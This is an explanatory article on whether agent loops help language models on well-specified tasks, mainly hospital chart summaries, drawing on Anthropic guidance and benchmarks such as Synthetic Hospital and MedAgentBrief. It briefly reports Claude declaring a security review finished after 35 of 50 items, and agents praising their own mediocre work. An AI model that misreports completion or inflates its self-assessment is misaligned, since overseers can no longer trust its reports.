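# Does giving a language model more autonomy improve its work on well-specified tasks?

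## What autonomy means here and what a fair comparison holds fixed

A large language model is a program that takes in text, called the prompt, and produces text in reply. Providers measure and price both in tokens, which are words or parts of words. By itself, a model answers once and stops. Developers can wrap it in software that calls it several times and gives it tools such as a search function. The software may also let the model choose its next step, in which case the system is called an agent. An agent's autonomy is the share of decisions the developer leaves to the model about what evidence to use, what to do next and when to stop.

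Autonomy uses more tokens and time, and it lets a model fail in new ways. It may still be clearly worthwhile on an open-ended job, since nobody could have written the steps in advance. Its value is less obvious on a well-specified task, where someone has defined the inputs, the required output and the test of success before work begins.

### One hospital stay, three designs

Suppose a patient's nine-day hospital stay produced sixty notes: an admission note, daily progress notes, nursing entries, laboratory results, scan reports and a discharge drug list. The patient's regular doctor needs a one-page summary under fixed headings.

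The simplest design is a single call. The developer's code puts all sixty notes into the prompt in date order and adds the instructions, and the model writes the page in one pass, without tools. Researchers call this full context, because the model has all the relevant material from the start. If the notes are too long to fit, the code can search them first and put only the best-matching passages into the prompt. This is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). In basic RAG, the search runs before the model reads anything, so the model has no more control than it does with full context.

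In a fixed workflow, the developer sets the order of the steps. For each day of the stay, one call extracts the diagnoses, procedures and drug changes. Another call merges the nine lists and removes duplicates. A third writes the page from the merged list, and a last one checks each sentence against the notes and flags any it cannot support. The steps are the same whether the stay was uneventful or the patient nearly died.

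An agent gets the instructions and a few tools, such as tools to search the notes, open a note and fetch laboratory results. It might open the discharge list and find that a blood-pressure drug from the admission note is missing. It searches for the drug's name, learns that the patient's kidneys began to fail on day four, fetches the kidney results, opens the specialist's note, decides it has enough information and writes the page. It will take a different route for the next patient. This cycle of acting, reading the result and acting again is called the agent loop. In ReAct, a common form of the loop, the model alternates written reasoning with tool use.

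The harness, or scaffold, is the software that runs the loop. According to Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026), it includes the loop, the tools, context management and the guardrails. The model keeps nothing between turns, so the harness has to resend the history each time, which is one reason agents cost more.

The agent in the example found out why the drug had stopped by following a trail through the chart, but it can miss things this way. If a nurse recorded a fall on day six and nothing else in the chart mentions it, the agent may never open that note. The single call had the note in its prompt, though among fifty-nine others.

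### Where the vocabulary comes from

The usual definitions come from *Building effective agents*, a December 2024 post by Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The post groups all these designs beyond the single call as "agentic systems" and divides them into workflows and agents. In a workflow, code written in advance directs the models and tools, while in an agent, the models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". The programmer Simon Willison welcomed the clarity in a note also titled *Building effective agents*. He complained that the word "agent" has many meanings and that most people who use it assume everyone shares theirs.

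The post advises finding the simplest solution that works and adding complexity only when needed. It says a single call, with retrieval and worked examples in the prompt, is enough for many applications. It recommends workflows for well-defined tasks, where they offer predictability, and agents for problems where nobody can foresee the number of steps. Read literally, this advice argues against using agents on well-specified tasks, but an appendix to the same post names coding as one of the two most promising uses for agents, partly because the problems are well defined and automated tests can check the result.

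The two pieces of advice are consistent if what matters is whether the model can test its work as it goes. A coding agent can run the tests, read the failure and try again, but nothing in a patient's chart will show an agent that its summary left out something important. This is an inference from the post, which is based on work with dozens of customer teams rather than controlled comparisons.

Anthropic still advises developers to start simple, but it has changed which designs it considers simple. In 2024 it ranked a single call as simplest, then a workflow, then an agent. By March 2026 it had reversed the last two. *Common workflow patterns for AI agents* (2026) tells developers to try a planned pipeline first as one agent, with the steps written into its prompt, and to split it into a workflow only if that agent cannot do the job reliably. In October, Anthropic's *Building agents* (2026)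 recommended that many companies fold their routers, planners and specialist subagents into one main loop. In the company's comparisons across several customers' systems, a single agent that could open extra instructions as needed frequently beat both one all-purpose prompt and a set of subagents on quality, often at lower cost. These are a vendor's comparisons on its customers' systems, so they are better evidence of what Anthropic now recommends than of the size of any gain.

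In 2024, a "simple" system was one that had few hand-built parts and left few decisions to the model. Now "simple" means only that it has few hand-built parts. The two criteria can conflict, since one agent with five tools takes less code than a five-step workflow but has much more autonomy. The guidance continues to move toward more autonomy. In November 2026, Anthropic published a guide to "always-on" agents, which run indefinitely and decide when to act.

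The 2024 distinction between workflows and agents has also become less clear. Since mid-2026, Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, has been able to write a workflow for the task at hand, as the company's *A harness for every task* (2026) describes. The model writes a script that starts and coordinates subagents, and according to Anthropic's documentation, a separate program runs the script. By the 2024 definitions, the model acts as an agent when it writes the script, which then runs as a workflow.

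### Four decisions inside the word "agentic"

It helps to ask four questions about any system instead of relying on the label "autonomous": who chooses the evidence the model reads, who chooses the next step, who decides that the work is done, and how many model instances take part, each with its own role or context.

| Design | Evidence | Next step | Stopping | Instances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single call with full context | Developer | None to choose | Ends after one answer | One |
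| RAG, then a single call | Developer's search code | Developer | Ends after one answer | One |
| Fixed workflow | Developer | Developer | Developer | One or several |
| Agent with search tools | Model | Model | Model, up to a limit in the harness | One |
| Agent given full context | Developer | Model | Model, up to a limit in the harness | One |
| Multi-agent system in a fixed order | Usually developer | Developer | Developer | Several |

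Real systems are often mixed. In one workflow from the 2024 post, a central model decides the subtasks and assigns them to other models, so it has a lot of influence over the next step.

Each decision can also affect results separately. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.6 scored 45.3% on BrowseComp, a web-browsing benchmark, when it couldn't filter what its tools returned, and 61.6% when it could write code to do so. That is a large gain from letting the model decide which evidence reaches its context, but it is weak evidence about the effect of handing over other decisions. A model that decides when to stop, for instance, may stop too soon. Anthropic's guide to model-written workflows describes Claude declaring a security review finished after 35 of 50 items.

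The number of instances is often the most visible feature of a system, but it is the poorest guide to autonomy. *Agentic AI in Healthcare & Medicine* (Vatsal, Dubey and Singh, 2026) reviewed 49 studies of healthcare agents. About 82% had a full multi-agent design, in which several instances pass work to one another, and about 92% had no way of starting work in response to an event. A system can evidently have many instances and little initiative, though neither figure shows how many of the 49 were fixed workflows.

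Systems that vendors describe as teams of agents can still follow a fixed plan. An undated white paper, Anthropic's *Building Effective AI Agents*, describes an automated data-analysis service in which every request passes through a "scoping agent", a "data engineering agent" and an "analysis agent", in that order, and then goes to review. In its loan-application example, one agent collects the documents and four others assess different risks in parallel, again by a preset plan. The paper calls such workflows "predefined and static", but a buyer who hears only the agents' names could easily assume they have more autonomy. An agent may have some autonomy within a step, for example if the analysis agent picks its own statistical tests, but the developer decides how the steps are arranged.

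*Tiered Agentic Oversight* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that falls between the two. It checks the safety of medical answers using model instances arranged in three tiers, modelled on nurses, physicians and specialists. At the start, one component picks the roles a case needs and another assigns them to tiers. After that, an instance can flag the case for the tier above, which can accept it or send it back, but no new instance can join, however uncertain the others become. The models decide how far to escalate a case within a structure the researchers built.

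Many designs end up with more parts than they need. One reason, according to Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026), is that teams choose a pattern because it sounds sophisticated. Another, from the October guidance, is that companies give each department its own subagent, so the system copies the organisation chart.

### Why a summary is only partly well specified

Software repair is close to an ideal well-specified task. The input is code and a bug report, the output is a change to the code, and a set of tests passes or fails. A hospital summary also has a defined input, the patient's notes, and a defined output format, since the hospital can set the headings and length. But it has no equivalent set of tests, because the hospital cannot specify in advance which of several hundred facts in the chart belong in the summary.

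What a good summary of a patient's chart includes depends on who will read it. *Synthetic Hospital* (Park, Chen and Dettmers, 2026) presents a benchmark built from invented patients. One of them, a 58-year-old man, has three hospital encounters, for a perforated appendix, a diabetic crisis and respiratory failure. The answer key for his general summary lists 20 findings. The benchmark also requires separate summaries of the same chart for endocrinology, general surgery, gastroenterology and pulmonology, and scores each by what matters to that specialty.

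An answer key turns the judgement into something a program can score, usually with F1, a number from 0 to 1 that combines how much of the right material a summary found (recall) with how much of what it included was right (precision):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a summary reports 16 findings, and 12 of them are among the 20 on the answer key. Recall is 12/20, or 0.60, precision is 12/16, or 0.75, and F1 is about 0.67. The score is exact, but the key depends on someone's judgment of which findings are relevant, so a system can lose points for including a true fact that a different doctor would have wanted.

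An autonomous agent needs some signal to decide what to do next. When an engineer at Anthropic built agents for web design in early 2026, the models tended to praise their own work even when it was obviously mediocre, and a separate evaluator with written criteria worked better. An agent summarising a chart has much the same problem when it has to judge whether it has read enough.

### What has to stay the same

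A comparison of designs is informative only if the design is the main thing that differs, but at least five other things tend to change with it.

The model is the most obvious thing to hold fixed. In another set of BrowseComp results from Anthropic, Sonnet 4.5 stayed at 43%, Opus 4.5 reached 68% and Opus 4.6 reached 84%, all with the same setup for summarising their earlier context. Comparing a new agent on a new model with a single call to last year's model could show a gain of that size even if the agent's loop contributed nothing. Systems that mix models are even harder to compare, because performance can also depend on where each model is placed. Kim and colleagues found that placing stronger models in the lower tiers raised performance by more than 2% over less favourable arrangements.

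The standard way to find out what one component contributes is an ablation, an experiment that removes only that component and measures the change. The result is hard to interpret if anything else changes at the same time. The Anthropic engineer who was working on a harness for building whole applications first cut it back drastically, couldn't tell which parts had mattered, and then began removing them one at a time. But Anthropic released Opus 4.6 during the work, and the engineer stopped dividing the job into short "sprints" at about the same time as switching to the new model. The later results therefore reflect both changes. They do suggest that a component can stop being useful when the model changes, since the evaluator that had caught serious faults with Opus 4.5 became unnecessary on tasks that Opus 4.6 handled reliably alone.

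Prompt effort is easier to overlook. In the web-design work, the first drafts were already noticeably better than those from a model with no special prompting, before the evaluator had given any feedback, partly because of how the criteria were worded. If someone spends a month refining an agent's instructions and an afternoon on the single call, the comparison will mostly measure that difference in effort. The comparison can also be biased against the agent, since agents perform badly when their tools are poorly described. Schluntz and Zhang spent more time on the tools of their software-repair agent than on its overall prompt, and eliminated one class of error by requiring full file paths.

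A fair comparison also controls the evidence each system can reach. If the agent can search all sixty notes while the single call sees only the first ten, any advantage may come from the other fifty. If the single call gets all sixty and the agent has to search for them, the agent is at a disadvantage. The cleanest test gives both the same notes at the start, so that only the loop differs, and adds a third condition in which the agent has to search. The difference in results between the two agent conditions is the effect of letting the model choose its evidence.

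Budget, whether in tokens, money or time, is the hardest condition to equalise. The Anthropic engineer asked both a lone agent and the full harness to build a program for making retro video games. The harness cost over twenty times as much and produced a playable game, while the lone agent's game was broken. The larger system did succeed, but the test doesn't show what the lone agent would have done with twenty attempts, or with the 16-feature specification that the harness's planner had written from the same one-sentence request. Part of the gain may have come from specifying the task properly. A single call cannot usefully spend twenty times the tokens on one answer. A developer can run it many times and take a vote, but that makes it a workflow. When the budgets cannot be matched, the comparison has to report how much each system used alongside its score.

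The way researchers score unfinished runs can alone reverse a result. An agent may reach its step limit before it has written anything, while a single call nearly always returns some answer. Suppose an agent completes 90 of 100 summaries with an average F1 of 0.60, and a single call completes all 100 with an average of 0.57. The agent wins by 0.03 if the researchers drop the ten missing summaries, but loses by 0.03 if they score them as zero, which lowers its average to 0.54. Zero is the fairer score for a hospital that needs every summary, but it combines poor writing and failure to finish in one number, and a higher step limit might fix only the failure to finish.

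## Synthetic Hospital: the same patient charts with and without an agent loop

Few experiments separate the effect of an agent loop from the effect of making the model find its own evidence. Park and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University did so in September 2026 with Synthetic Hospital, their benchmark of invented patients. They gave the same charts to the same models in a single call, in an agent loop with the chart already in the prompt, and in an agent loop where the model had to look everything up. On chart summaries, using a loop with the chart already in the prompt cut the strongest model's score by more than 40% compared with the single call. On diagnosis, the agents that looked things up scored much higher than the single call.

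Both results depend on what the benchmark counts as a right answer, so its construction matters.

### Building the charts and the answer keys

Patient charts contain only what somebody wrote down, so when a model's answer disagrees with the chart, it can be hard to tell which is wrong. Privacy rules also stop hospitals from publishing real charts. Park and colleagues therefore built charts from 7,003 practice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, most of which describe a patient with a known correct diagnosis.

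The language model Kimi 2.5 extracted the diagnoses and clinical findings from each question and labelled every finding as key, supporting, background or a distractor. Code then matched the terms to standard medical vocabularies. The result is a graph, a network that links diagnoses to the findings that indicate them.

Next, a program grouped questions that could plausibly describe the same person. The patients described had to be the same sex and close in age, with no conflicts in their smoking or drinking histories. Each new question also had to share a diagnosis with at least one already in the group. This turned 5,602 of the questions into 1,268 patients with two to eight encounters each. Kimi 2.5 wrote a background profile and a timeline for each patient and revised the later notes to mention earlier visits. For nearly every task, the answer key comes from the graph, so errors in the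 prose cannot change it.

In every note after the first, code adds a list of active problems to the past medical history. This list includes the correct diagnosis from each earlier encounter, which matters for the diagnosis results.

The agent experiment used four tasks.

| Task | What the model produces | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| Patient diagnosis | A problem list covering all encounters | F1, with severe diagnoses counting for more |
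| Summarisation | A summary of the whole chart | Share of the key findings that the summary mentions |
| Evidence retrieval | A ranking of chart sections by relevance to the patient's diagnoses | Share of the top five sections that the answer key grades as relevant |
| Imaging indication | The clinical question behind a vaguely worded scan order | F1 over the medical concepts in the question |

Park and colleagues call the summary score "finding-level F1", but it is recall. Their appendix defines it as the fraction of key findings present in the summary, and for all ten models they tested, the score and the omission rate add up to exactly 1. The score therefore doesn't penalize long or padded summaries.

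Each summary key lists at most 20 findings, and the average is 18.8. For the 58-year-old man with three encounters, the key reaches the limit before covering the third, when he was in intensive care with respiratory failure. A summary of his chart therefore gets no credit for findings that appear only in that encounter.

### What the physicians checked

Ten licensed physicians each read ten charts, five synthetic and five from MIMIC-IV, a database of real hospital records, and judged which were real. They were right in 53 of 100 judgments, about the rate expected from guessing. The researchers had first converted the real charts to the synthetic format and removed sections that only one kind of chart could have, so the physicians had to judge by the clinical content and the writing. The result is reassuring, though five real charts are a small sample.

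For a second check, a physician listed 119 pairs of diagnoses that the graph ought to link, such as diabetes and chronic kidney disease, before the researchers built it. The finished graph linked 111 of these pairs, 15 of them only because physicians added links by hand. Nobody has yet measured how many false links it contains. The links determine which findings matter to a particular specialty and do not affect what belongs in a general summary.

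As a check, seven physicians did the tasks for 13 patients. They averaged 0.664 on diagnosis, similar to the better models, and 0.888 on evidence retrieval, above every model. On summarisation they averaged 0.051, and the best physician scored about 0.10.

A mismatch between the question and the answer key is a more likely explanation than doctors missing 95% of what matters in a chart. The task is to give the patient's "current active problem list and clinical trajectory", but the key counts individual findings such as fever, rebound tenderness and excessive thirst. A doctor who writes that the patient had a perforated appendix with septic shock, followed eight months later by a diabetic crisis, has answered the question but may have mentioned almost none of those findings.

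The summary score is therefore a poor measure of whether a doctor would find a summary useful. It can still show a difference between two designs if both produce the same kind of text. But if working in a loop made a model write more tersely, as a doctor would, its score would fall even if its summaries were no worse.

### Three conditions and two differences

For the agent experiment, Park and colleagues used 100 patients and three models: OpenAI's GPT 5.3, Mistral Large and Meta's Llama 4 Scout. In the first condition, the model gets the full context in a single call. In the second, an agent gets the same material, a budget of 40 actions and 13 tools modelled on a commercial hospital record system. In the third, the agent has the same tools and budget but starts with only a patient identifier. All three conditions omit the doctors' own assessments and plans, which could give the answer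 away.

An agent that uses all 40 of its actions loses its retrieval tools and must answer in one last turn. If the harness still can't parse a response, the session scores zero.

The researchers then compute two differences:

loop effect = full-context agent − single call

self-retrieval effect = self-retrieving agent − full-context agent

On summarisation, GPT 5.3 scored 0.342 in a single call, 0.196 as an agent with the chart in its prompt and 0.142 as an agent that did its own retrieval. So:

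loop effect = 0.196 − 0.342 = −0.146

self-retrieval effect = 0.142 − 0.196 = −0.054

The answer key listed about 19 findings on average. The single call mentioned six or seven of them, the full-context agent fewer than four, and the agent that had to retrieve information itself fewer than three. Nearly three-quarters of the total drop was between the single call and the full-context agent, which didn't have to search for anything.

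Besides the repeated cycle of acting and reading, the loop effect includes three other differences, any of which could lower the full-context agent's score. The agent has 13 tools to choose from, can fetch text already in its prompt, and must answer at the end of a session that may be long.

### Results on the four tasks

The full results are below. Some differences are off by 0.001 because of rounding.

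| Task | Model | Single call | Full-context agent | Self-retrieving agent | Loop effect | Self-retrieval effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient diagnosis | GPT 5.3 | 0.705 | 0.661 | 0.841 | −0.043 | +0.180 |
| | Mistral Large | 0.669 | 0.628 | 0.810 | −0.042 | +0.183 |
| | Llama 4 Scout | 0.554 | 0.794 | 0.894 | +0.240 | +0.099 |
| Summarisation | GPT 5.3 | 0.342 | 0.196 | 0.142 | −0.146 | −0.054 |
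| | Mistral Large | 0.260 | 0.186 | 0.142 | −0.074 | −0.044 |
| | Llama 4 Scout | 0.255 | 0.116 | 0.092 | −0.140 | −0.024 |
| Evidence retrieval | GPT 5.3 | 0.826 | 0.668 | 0.674 | −0.158 | +0.006 |
| | Mistral Large | 0.820 | 0.654 | 0.796 | −0.166 | +0.142 |
| | Llama 4 Scout | 0.737 | 0.549 | 0.525 | −0.187 | −0.024 |
| Imaging indication | GPT 5.3 | 0.519 | 0.505 | 0.521 | −0.014 | +0.016 |
| | Mistral Large | 0.438 | 0.422 | 0.417 | −0.015 | −0.005 |
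| | Llama 4 Scout | 0.400 | 0.164 | 0.202 | −0.237 | +0.039 |

Outside diagnosis, the loop lowered all nine scores. Two of the drops, for GPT 5.3 and Mistral Large on imaging, are too small to mean much with 100 patients. The other seven range from 0.07 to 0.24. Also making the agent find its own evidence usually had little further effect, changing the score by at most 0.03 in five of the nine cases. The largest change was a gain, for Mistral Large on evidence retrieval.

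For diagnosis, by contrast, the self-retrieving agent beat the single call by 0.14 for both GPT 5.3 and Mistral Large and by 0.34 for Llama 4 Scout. These large gains came with the design that gave the model the most autonomy. Llama 4 Scout ranked ninth of ten in the benchmark's main single-call test of diagnosis, but as a self-retrieving agent it scored 0.894, the highest diagnosis score in the agent experiment.

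### Localised and scattered evidence

Park and colleagues attribute the split to how widely the evidence is spread through the chart. They argue that the evidence for summaries, evidence retrieval and imaging questions is comparatively localised, so code can collect it in advance, and a loop adds opportunities for error without adding information. For diagnosis, the evidence is scattered across encounters, and an agent that navigates the chart selectively can assemble it better than a model that gets everything at once. They suggest a scripted search followed by a single call wherever the search is reliable, and agents where gathering and assembling the evidence is central to the task.

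The explanation is plausible, but it doesn't fit the benchmark's answer keys very well, because summary keys draw on evidence scattered across several encounters. The key for the 58-year-old man, for example, includes rebound tenderness from his first visit and excessive urination from his second, eight months later.

The evidence for diagnosis is less scattered than it looks, because the last note already lists the earlier diagnoses. An agent that opened only the man's third note and copied out its problem list would have two of his three reference diagnoses without diagnosing anything itself. The benchmark gives these two a severity weight of 2 each and gives the third, respiratory failure, a weight of 3, so recall is (2 + 2) / (2 + 2 + 3), or 0.57. Precision is 1, because the scoring ignores conditions that are in the chart but not on the key. The resulting F1 is 0.73, equal to the best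 average among the ten models in the main single-call test.

The single call also had those lists in its prompt, so the shortcut can't by itself explain the agents' advantage. Perhaps an agent that opens the latest note separately is more likely to notice the list than a model reading it in the middle of a long chart. That would be a real benefit of choosing what to read, but a different one from assembling scattered evidence. It might also explain how a weak model did so well. Scoring only the diagnosis from each patient's last encounter, which no later note repeats, would help test this explanation.

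The length of the required answer may also matter. Answer keys average 3.6 entries for a diagnosis and 18.8 for a summary. An agent that reads selectively could find the few main diagnoses and still miss most of the individual findings. This could be why self-retrieval helped with diagnosis and hurt summaries. It can't explain why the agent loop led to more omissions in summaries, because the full-context agent had the chart in its prompt and still left out more than the single call did.

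### How much of the loss comes from unfinished sessions

The agents' averages count failed sessions as zeros. Park and colleagues don't report how many sessions failed, but the scores put some limits on the number.

With GPT 5.3, the full-context agent averaged 0.196 on summaries, compared with 0.342 for the single call. Failed sessions probably don't account for the whole loss. If the agent's finished summaries were as good as the single call's, 43% of its sessions must have failed. The same agent scored 0.661 on diagnosis, so at most 34% of its sessions can have failed there, even if every other answer was perfect. On imaging it came within 0.014 of the single call, so few sessions can have failed unless the finished answers were better than the single call's. Summaries are longer and may fail more often by breaking the required format, but the finished ones probably also mentioned fewer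 findings.

The agents' low scores on evidence retrieval seem to come mainly from missing answers. About 71% of all chart sections count as relevant in the answer key, so picking five at random should score about 0.71. All three models beat that in a single call, but every full-context agent scored below it, with Llama 4 Scout's at 0.549. Many sessions probably returned no ranking or an incomplete one, since a loop is unlikely to have made the models worse than chance at recognising relevant text. The single call's 0.826 is also less impressive given how high the chance score is.

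Failed sessions took in 145,000 tokens on average, against 60,000 for successful ones, and often ended in malformed output. Park and colleagues infer that long sessions overwhelm smaller models, and they say the loop's penalty grows as models get weaker. Their imaging results fit that claim, but their summary results don't, because the strongest model did not have the smallest loss in either absolute or relative terms. On summaries, Mistral Large lost the least, 0.074 (28% of its single-call score), while GPT 5.3 lost 0.146 (43%) and Llama 4 Scout lost 0.140 (55%).

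These results all come from one harness, as the researchers acknowledge, and a different one might lose fewer sessions. The harness in *PhysicianBench* (2026), another benchmark for agents that work in hospital record systems, prevents a single oversized search result from filling the context and gives the agent instructions for narrowing the search. It ends a session when the agent makes the same call with the same result five times in a row. It also accepts any reply without a tool call as the final answer, which might keep some responses that a stricter harness would reject. If much of the loop effect comes from lost sessions, changes like these could reduce it without changing the model.

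### Which prompt the single call used

The paper reports two single-call summarisation scores for GPT 5.3, 0.489 in the main comparison of ten models and 0.342 in the agent experiment. The main comparison covered 200 patients and used a structured prompt, which adds standardised medical terms for the concepts in the chart. Park and colleagues don't say which prompt produced the 0.342 score.

Between the two experiments, the single-call summary scores drop by nearly the same amount for all three models (0.147 for GPT 5.3, 0.156 for Mistral Large and 0.148 for Llama 4 Scout). On the other three tasks, each model's single-call scores agree to within 0.02, so the different number of patients is unlikely to explain the drop. Something about the summary set-up must have changed, most likely the prompt.

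For GPT 5.3, the drop is as large as the loop effect. The prompt also made a large difference in the researchers' own pilot, on 75 items. GPT 5.3 scored 0.320 on summaries with plain instructions (a zero-shot prompt), 0.411 with the structured prompt, and 0.269 with a prompt that took the model through worked examples and reasoning steps. The gap between the best and worst prompts was 0.142, almost exactly the size of the loop effect. For Mistral Large, the gap was 0.105, larger than its loop effect of 0.074.

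The agents look even worse beside the structured prompt's 0.489, but that may not be the fairer baseline. The structured prompt's hints come from the same kind of medical coding as the answer key, and the researchers avoided such hints for the specialty summaries so as not to leak the key. If neither the single call nor the agent had the hints, the agent's 0.196 should be compared with the single call's 0.342. It is unknown how the agent would have done with a better prompt of its own. The direction of the loop's effect on summaries looks fairly solid, since all three models show it, but its size could easily change with another prompt.

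Evidence retrieval is also sensitive to wording. When GPT 5.3 rewrote 100 charts without changing the medical facts, four models' retrieval scores fell by 0.06 to 0.14. Their summary scores changed by less than 0.03.

### Omission, here and in real records

In the main comparison, the ten models' single-call summaries left out between 45% and 62% of the key findings, while their rates of invented findings were all below 1%. GPT 5.3 left out 51%. The agents' answers covered even fewer of the key findings, even though a loop lets an agent go back to the chart and look for what it missed.

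Models also err mainly by omission when they work from real charts. *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records* (Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 508 questions about 68 Stanford patients, who had a median of 400 notes each. Even the best combination of model and method missed about a quarter of the facts in the reference answers. In a sample of responses, 99.2% of the stated facts were faithful to the record.

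One of their methods was an agent that searched the notes repeatedly and decided when to stop. Another was a single call with as many recent notes as would fit in the prompt. The agent's recall of the reference facts was 0.08 lower than the single call's with Claude Opus 4.7 and 0.04 lower with Claude Haiku 4.5. These differences combine the loop effect with the self-retrieval effect, so we can't tell which was responsible. But they show that an agent can do worse than a single call on real records, with a different harness, even when the chart is often too long to fit in the prompt.

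The Stanford results also support Park and colleagues' practical advice. A scripted search that ranked passages by similarity of meaning, followed by a single model call, matched or beat the prompt full of recent notes and used 69% fewer tokens on average. The agent did no better than the scripted search.

The best support for the scattered-evidence explanation comes from *ObGynLongBench* (Xiang, Bao and colleagues, 2026), a set of 1,500 multiple-choice questions about clinical decisions in 976 real pregnancies. Models did much worse when given the full record instead of only the relevant evidence. The accuracy of Gemini 3 Flash, the best of the 17 models tested, fell from 79.1% to 68.7%. Scattered evidence was generally harder to use. With the full record, Claude Haiku 4.5 got 63.0% of questions right when one visible item was enough, and 52.3% when the evidence was spread over the pregnancy.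 An agent that first identified the decision it faced and then searched for the evidence did best among the ways of reading the record that were compared. *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026) tests agents on real cancer charts.

The pregnancy questions also resemble Synthetic Hospital's diagnosis task in having short answers. An agent can search a long record for the few facts that determine the answer and ignore the rest. A summary needs many facts from all over the chart, and the agents did worse on summaries than a single call did.

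## Summaries written by multi-step systems: MedAgentBrief, AgenticSum and ReSUM

In Park and colleagues' experiment, models mentioned fewer of the key findings in a patient's chart when they worked in an agent loop than when they worked in a single call. But a developer can also go beyond a single call with a fixed workflow, whose steps might read the notes one at a time or check the draft against the record. Three recent summarisation systems work roughly this way. Their developers call all three "agentic" or "multi-agent", though they set the order of the steps themselves.

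### What the models decide

Stanford researchers built MedAgentBrief to draft the hospital course, the part of a discharge summary that recounts what happened during the stay. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (Grolleau, Alsentzer and colleagues, 2025) describes three stages. The model first writes a draft from the admission note and the last progress note. Code then gives it the remaining progress notes in date order, one per call, and the model works anything important into the summary, tagged with its source note. Finally, the model looks for claims that the notes don't support, and code turns the tags into citations. A patient with 12 progress notes, the median in the researchers' test, needs about 13 calls. The model judges what matters in each note, but it can't skip a note or stop early.

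AgenticSum has five components that its developers call agents. As Piya and Beheshti (2026), in *AgenticSum*, explain, the first keeps a fixed proportion of the sentences in a clinical note, and the second drafts a summary from them. The third checks each sentence of the draft in two ways. It asks a model whether the note explicitly supports the sentence, and it measures the model's attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier token influences the next one:

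grounding score of a token = attention on the source note / total attention

The fourth component rewrites any sentence that has a low average score or that the note doesn't support, and the check then runs again. The fifth component, the "clinical supervisor", uses a formula to determine when to stop. The process ends when the average grounding score barely changes, when no new sentence fails the check, or when the system reaches a limit on rounds, so the number of rounds varies.

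ReSUM (Sonali, Varshney and Ekbal, 2026) answers questions about long meetings, such as what a professor thought of a particular proposal. A planner reads the question and transcript, picks the parts to search and writes instructions for the other components. A retriever selects speaking turns from those parts, and a summariser writes an answer from those turns alone. A critic then reviews the plan, evidence and summary, and either accepts the result or returns it to the planner. The system allows three rounds.

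| System | Who chooses the evidence | Who chooses the order of steps | Who decides to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedAgentBrief | Developer: every note, in a set order | Developer | Developer |
| AgenticSum | A scoring formula | Developer | A formula, with a limit on rounds |
| ReSUM | Model | Developer | Model, up to three rounds |

MedAgentBrief is a fixed workflow in the strict sense. AgenticSum is close to one, with a loop that the model doesn't control. ReSUM lets models make two of the three decisions, so any gain could come from autonomy as well as from checking.

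### Reading every note in turn

Of the three, MedAgentBrief has had the clearest test against a single model call. Grolleau and colleagues used the records of 30 Stanford patients. For each patient, senior physicians picked three facts from the original discharge summary that a good summary must contain, 90 facts in all. The researchers gave the same notes to the same models, either in a single prompt or through the MedAgentBrief workflow.

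Ten language models voted on whether each summary contained each fact. To check this jury, seven physicians judged 60 of the summaries. On those written with GPT-4o, the jury's agreement with the physicians' majority was 0.81, corrected for chance, while a single physician's agreement with the others averaged 0.67. The jury was therefore a reasonable substitute for a physician, at least for judging whether a fact was present.

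With every model tested, the workflow included more of the facts but cost more and took longer. With GPT-4o, the share of facts included rose from 48% to 65%, about 15 more facts out of 90, or one more for every two patients.

The final check probably contributed little to this gain, because it is meant to catch unsupported claims, not add missing facts. The note-by-note reading is a more likely cause. A fact that appears in only one note is probably easier to miss when the model reads the whole chart in a single prompt than when it reads that note with little else. The workflow's effect on false statements was less consistent. According to the supplement to *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*, summaries from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 contradicted fewer of the key facts with the workflow, but some other models did no better or slightly worse.

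The comparison has an important gap because a system that revises its summary after every note may simply write a longer one, which has more chances to include a given fact. The researchers acknowledge that their score doesn't measure conciseness. The test also doesn't show how well a single call could have done with a more carefully developed prompt.

### A pilot with no comparison group

Stanford then tried MedAgentBrief on a hospital unit with 24 beds and 11 physicians, from August 1 to October 11, 2025. The results appeared in JAMA Network Open in May 2026. Each night, the workflow used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to draft a summary for every patient, and the physicians received the drafts by email each morning. They could edit or ignore the drafts, and they used the text in 219 of 384 discharges (57%).

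The main outcome was potential harm. Physicians gave feedback on 100 unedited summaries and rated 88 as having no potential for harm, one as likely to cause moderate harm and none as likely to cause severe harm. They found omissions in 25 of the summaries, inaccuracies in 20 and invented content in two. This sample probably makes the system look better than it is. Only 12 of the summaries came from the 165 discharges where physicians had ignored the draft, and physicians had used the rest. If they ignored some drafts because of poor quality, most of those faults are missing from the figures.

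Stanford University's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026) explains the moderate-harm rating. The draft correctly reported that a patient had switched from intravenous to oral antibiotics, but omitted that the patient had already finished a nine-day course of treatment and was taking the oral drug to prevent infection because of an unrelated condition. Independent reviewers later decided that the summary posed no risk. A check for unsupported statements would have passed the draft because its statement about the switch was true.

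Average burnout fell from 1.75 to 1.20 on a scale from 0 to 4, a statistically significant change, although TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing* reports that scores rose for two of the ten physicians who answered both surveys. Physicians thought they were saving more than ten minutes per summary, but the largest reduction recorded in computer logs was 2.9 minutes, from 10.7 to 7.8, which was not statistically significant (P = 0.13). Two of the seven physicians with earlier data took longer than before.

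None of this can show that the extra steps were worthwhile. The pilot had a single arm: every physician received the same kind of draft, and the researchers compared the results with the months before, when there were no AI drafts. Burnout may have dropped because physicians no longer had to start from a blank page, in which case a draft from one good prompt might have helped as much. A quieter season or the novelty of the tool could also explain the drop. To isolate the workflow's effect, a hospital would have to randomly assign patients to a single-call draft or a workflow draft, use the same model and notes for both, and not tell physicians which kind they were editing. The 17-point gain with GPT-4o in the earlier test doesn't establish that the workflow helped in the pilot either, because the pilot used a different, stronger model.

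A larger London study, also in JAMA Network Open, used the simpler design. Imperial College London, whose researchers ran the study, describes an application that uses GPT-4o mini to draft a summary from the electronic patient record. *AI discharge summaries outperform doctors in London trial* (Yesil, 2026) adds that the researchers developed the prompt with clinicians. Both accounts suggest that the application makes a single model call, with no separate checking or correction.

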